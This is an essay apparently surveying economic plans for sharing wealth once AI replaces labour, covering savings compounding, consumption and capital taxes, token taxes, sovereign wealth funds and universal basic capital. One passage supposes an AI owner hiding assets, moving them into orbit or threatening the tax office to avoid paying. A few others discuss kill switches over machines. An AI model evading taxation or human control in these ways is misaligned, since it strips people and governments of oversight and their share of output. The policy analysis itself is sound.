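People save different shares of their income, and the differences compound. Suppose two households each have $1 million, earn 10 per cent a year on it, and have no wages. If one saves 80 per cent of its income and the other saves 40 per cent, their fortunes grow by 8 and 4 per cent a year.

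| Years | Household that saves 80% | Household that saves 40% | Bigger saver's share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 25 | $6.8 million | $2.7 million | 72% |
| 50 | $47 million | $7.1 million | 87% |
| 100 | $2.2 billion | $51 million | 98% |

At first the bigger saver lives on $20,000 a year and the other household on $60,000. After about 30 years the bigger saver also spends more than the other household. It may earn a higher return too, because some of the fastest-growing companies take money only from large investors. At a 12 per cent annual return, it would have $9.6 billion after a century.

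In an economy that needs workers, such a gap partly corrects itself because the big savers' extra capital lowers interest rates and raises everyone's wages. Without wages, a household that starts with nothing still has nothing after a century. About a quarter of Americans today have no wealth or owe more than they own.

The forecast requires machines that can replace workers almost completely, which capital has not done so far. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found capital to be a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They use this finding to dispute Piketty's account of the past, but it also means their own forecast depends on a break with nearly everything economists have measured. If machines made most things cheap and people still wanted human nurses, actors and priests, they might spend most of their money on human work,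 and labour's share of income could even rise.

Inequality of this kind doesn't imply poverty either. The household that saves less still has $51 million after a century. It is poor only relative to the other household, which matters when both want the same piece of land or influence over the same politician.

One reader of the essay repeated Millidge's objection that AI systems, rather than anyone's heirs, will end up owning the capital. That seems less likely if the AI is aligned with its owners and passes the profits on to them. Trammell and Patel think a democracy would find it easier to redistribute wealth in an automated economy, because it would no longer have to let people keep their earnings to get them to work. They accept that people who can't go on strike need some other source of power, and suggest that the ability to cause damage might provide it, since AI could put dangerous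 weapons within many people's reach. The same reader made a better objection here, that engineered diseases threaten people far more than they threaten machines, and that a state that feared its citizens for this reason would have a motive to reduce their number.

### What to tax

A government that wants to share the gains can't rely on taxing wages if there are hardly any. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing consumption for as long as people own the machines and spend the proceeds. A 25 per cent tax on everything people buy reduces what all their money can buy by a fifth, including old fortunes, and it doesn't penalise saving.

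But a consumption tax collects little from an owner who spends little. In the first year of the example above, the household that saves less would pay three times as much tax as the other, although the two are equally rich. Trammell and Patel therefore want a tax on capital itself, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They admit that this would slow growth, because growth in an automated economy comes from saving. They would accept slower growth in order to spread ownership and the power that comes with it, as well as money to spend.

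A tax on capital also drives it abroad. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor might put all new money into the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at an interest rate of 5 per cent, or after no more than a year at 100 per cent. Robot factories don't need an educated population nearby, so they could be built almost anywhere, including in international waters. Governments could tax land, which can't be moved, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and a tax on them can't raise more than that.

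### Harvesting a growing stock

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems own the capital or a few owners have so much that they reinvest nearly all of it. Taxing consumption would then raise little, because most output would go into more machines or into the AI's own projects. The government would have to tax the capital directly, and setting the tax would be like deciding how much of a forest to cut each year. Taxing too much now would leave less capital to tax later, while taxing too little would let the capital grow without people getting any use out of it.

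Let *K* be the value of everything the AI owns. After the AI has spent what it wants on its own projects, the stock is worth *G* times as much as a year earlier. People then take a fraction *τ* of it, so they consume *τGK*, and (1 − *τ*)*GK* remains to grow. In the simplest version, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, so wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption. The logarithm of what people consume in year *t* is

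ln *τ* + *t* ln(1 − *τ*) + terms that don't depend on *τ*

Let *δ* be people's discount factor. Weighting each year by *δᵗ* and adding up all the years gives

ln *τ* / (1 − *δ*) + *δ* ln(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *δ*)²

This is largest when *τ* = 1 − *δ*. If people value a gain next year at 96 per cent of the same gain now, they should take 4 per cent of the stock each year. This rate does not depend on the growth factor *G* or the AI's goals.

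The next table shows why a higher rate yields less than people might expect. It starts with a stock worth $100 trillion that would grow by 20 per cent a year if people took nothing from it.

| Share people take each year | What they get in the first year | Growth of the stock | What they get 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 18.8% a year | $211 trillion |
| 4% | $4.8 trillion | 15.2% a year | $335 trillion |
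| 10% | $12 trillion | 8% a year | $121 trillion |

The 4 per cent tax applies to the whole stock, not just the year's gain, so it is heavier than it sounds. In the first year it takes $4.8 trillion, about a quarter of the $20 trillion increase.

The rate also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, as in some of Jones's examples, the formula becomes *τ* = 1 − √(*δ*/*G*), and the best rate for the same stock rises to about 11 per cent, because people who know they will be much richer later have less reason to wait. If the stock doubled every year, the best rate would be 31 per cent.

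All of this assumes that the AI pays its taxes. In the model, the AI decides how much to spend on its own projects, but it can't hide its assets, move them into orbit or threaten the tax office. In Thompson's model, by contrast, a strong AI taxes people. Who collects the tax depends on who can force the other to pay, which both models take as given. If a few very rich people own the capital, ordinary courts and police might be enough to collect the tax. If the AI itself owns it, people must either be able to cut off its power or have trained it to obey tax law even when it would rather not.

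Korinek and Lockwood calculate that an AI that simply wanted what is best for people would hand over the same 4 per cent without being taxed. The tax is therefore useful for an AI that has its own projects but still accepts the government's authority.

### From charity to kill switches

Once a government has the money, it can hand out cash, services or ownership. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main plans by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income.

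| Plan | Who controls the assets | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The rich, who give some of their income away | The donors change their minds or agree among themselves to stop |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, whom the state taxes to pay everyone cash | A state that no longer needs its citizens cuts the payments |
| Universal basic services | Mostly private owners, while the state provides food, housing and care | The state cuts the services, or provides things people don't want |
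| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Officials run the fund for themselves or their allies |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, as a shareholder | People sell their shares, or own too few to influence a company |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Each citizen, who can shut down particular machines | Blackmail, accidents, or someone who disables the switches |

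Trammell and Ho concede that the last plan could look cartoonish. They include it because people with kill switches could stop production by turning off their share of the robots, much as workers can by going on strike. Every other plan in the table depends on the legal system continuing to uphold people's claims after their work is no longer needed.

Trammell and Ho think it may be too pessimistic to expect such a system to collapse. Every rich country pays pensions to old people whose work it no longer needs. That is encouraging, but most voters and officials hope to be old one day, and old people have children who work and vote. If nobody worked, there would be no group of workers with similar reasons to support everyone else.

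The state might distribute ownership, rather than pay cash and let people buy shares if they want them, for three reasons. Many people might save too little, because they grew up in a world where they could always get a job. Wide ownership could also make it harder for anyone to assemble an army of drones, which would protect even people who own nothing. And a large fund can get people better returns by buying into private companies that turn small investors away, though officials would then manage people's stake in the machines.

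### Funds, pledges and taxes on tokens

AI companies have begun to propose plans of this kind. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which suggests a "Public Wealth Fund" for the United States. The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, OpenAI left it to politicians and AI firms to work out where the money would come from.

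One possible answer is to give the government shares in AI companies. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported very preliminary talks about giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, in the hope that other AI firms would do the same. Senator Bernie Sanders's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest American AI companies, paid in shares. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares and could block decisions that hurt the public.

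Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, according to a summary of the bill. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American if none of it went to public services. A fund with a 5 per cent stake in the same companies would pay each person about $100 a year. Neither payment would replace a wage today. If AI made the companies a hundred times as valuable, the payments would be $100,000 and $10,000.

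The two plans also differ in how much control they give over AI companies. A 5 per cent shareholder can't block much, while Sanders's commission could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. But any public stake gives the public a reason to oppose stopping a release. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about limiting OpenAI's models. Voters who lived on the dividend would also have a financial interest in those decisions.

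Companies could also make a binding promise, known as a windfall clause, to share their profits if these become enormous. For example, a company might pledge half of any yearly profit above $1 trillion. Because the company will probably never owe anything, the promise costs almost nothing to make now and is weak evidence that the company would pay. By the time the money was due, the company might be richer than the government whose courts would have to enforce the contract. Or a competitor that had promised nothing might win the race.

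A tax on AI use doesn't rely on anyone's generosity. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and *Token Taxes* proposes a surcharge on them at the point of sale, with audits of the numbers companies report. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final use. Someone who pays for an AI tutor would pay the tax, but a baker who uses AI to plan orders would not, because taxing the baker's tools makes bread more expensive to produce. Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on robots or computing hardware also make production more expensive and should mostly wait for the later stage, in which the AI owns the capital.

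A token tax is weak because AI owners may stop selling tokens. If an AI company uses its own models to design cars and run the factory, it sells cars instead of tokens, so the government would have to tax the cars.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting one or more companies build advanced AI under government rules, while encouraging people worldwide to buy their shares and making it less likely that a state will seize them. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, an advantage of this plan is that it relies on property rights, which people already understand and have long tested.

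The plan would spread ownership only to people who can afford to buy it. It would also leave founders and early investors with gigantic fortunes, which some critics find hard to accept because they think these people made the world more dangerous. Governments could tax those fortunes more heavily, but too heavy a tax would amount to the seizure Bostrom wants to prevent.

### Countries with no AI company

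Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or take shares in. OpenAI's fund would pay Americans, though the company says solutions "must ultimately be global".

These countries could also lose their usual way of getting richer. For about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive with imported machines and methods. If robots do the work, that advantage disappears. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but foreigners often own these resources, and they own about half of South Africa's.

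A token tax is one of the few plans that a country could adopt alone, because it collects money where people use AI, not where the computers are. Kenya, for example, could tax AI services that Kenyans buy from California. However, *Token Taxes* lists a possible veto by "AI superpowers" as an unsolved problem. A company could also threaten to withdraw its service, and a country whose hospitals relied on it would find the threat hard to resist.

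Buying shares early would give a country a claim on profits from the whole world. Sanders's figures imply that the companies in his bill are worth about $14 trillion. A country of 50 million people has about 0.6 per cent of the world's population, and buying the same fraction of those companies would cost it $85 billion, or $1,700 per person. That is about a year's income in many poor countries, so the people who most need a share would struggle to buy one and might need to be given it.

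### A small share of a very large economy

The gift wouldn't have to be large relative to what the givers had. Suppose everyone received $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, far more than most people have today. For 8.2 billion people, that would cost $328 trillion a year, nearly three times what the world now produces.

| Size of the world economy compared with today | Share needed to give everyone $40,000 a year |
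|---|---|
| 10 times | 27% |
| 100 times | 2.7% |
| 1,000 times | 0.27% |

A tax on natural resources could pay for this, even though Trammell and Patel consider it too small to limit inequality. If land and minerals still earned 5 per cent of income in an economy 100 times as large as today's, taxing away those earnings would raise about $600 trillion a year, or $73,000 per person. That would buy people medicine, machines and comfortable homes, but someone with a thousand times as much money could still outbid them for land.

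Most of the money would be earned where the mines, solar farms and factories were, so it would have to cross borders to reach everyone. Since the 1970s rich countries have given about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of their national income in foreign aid, even as they grew richer. In an economy 1,000 times as large, that share would be about enough for everyone. But the United States cancelled most of its aid programmes in 2025, and the people who depended on them had no vote in the decision.
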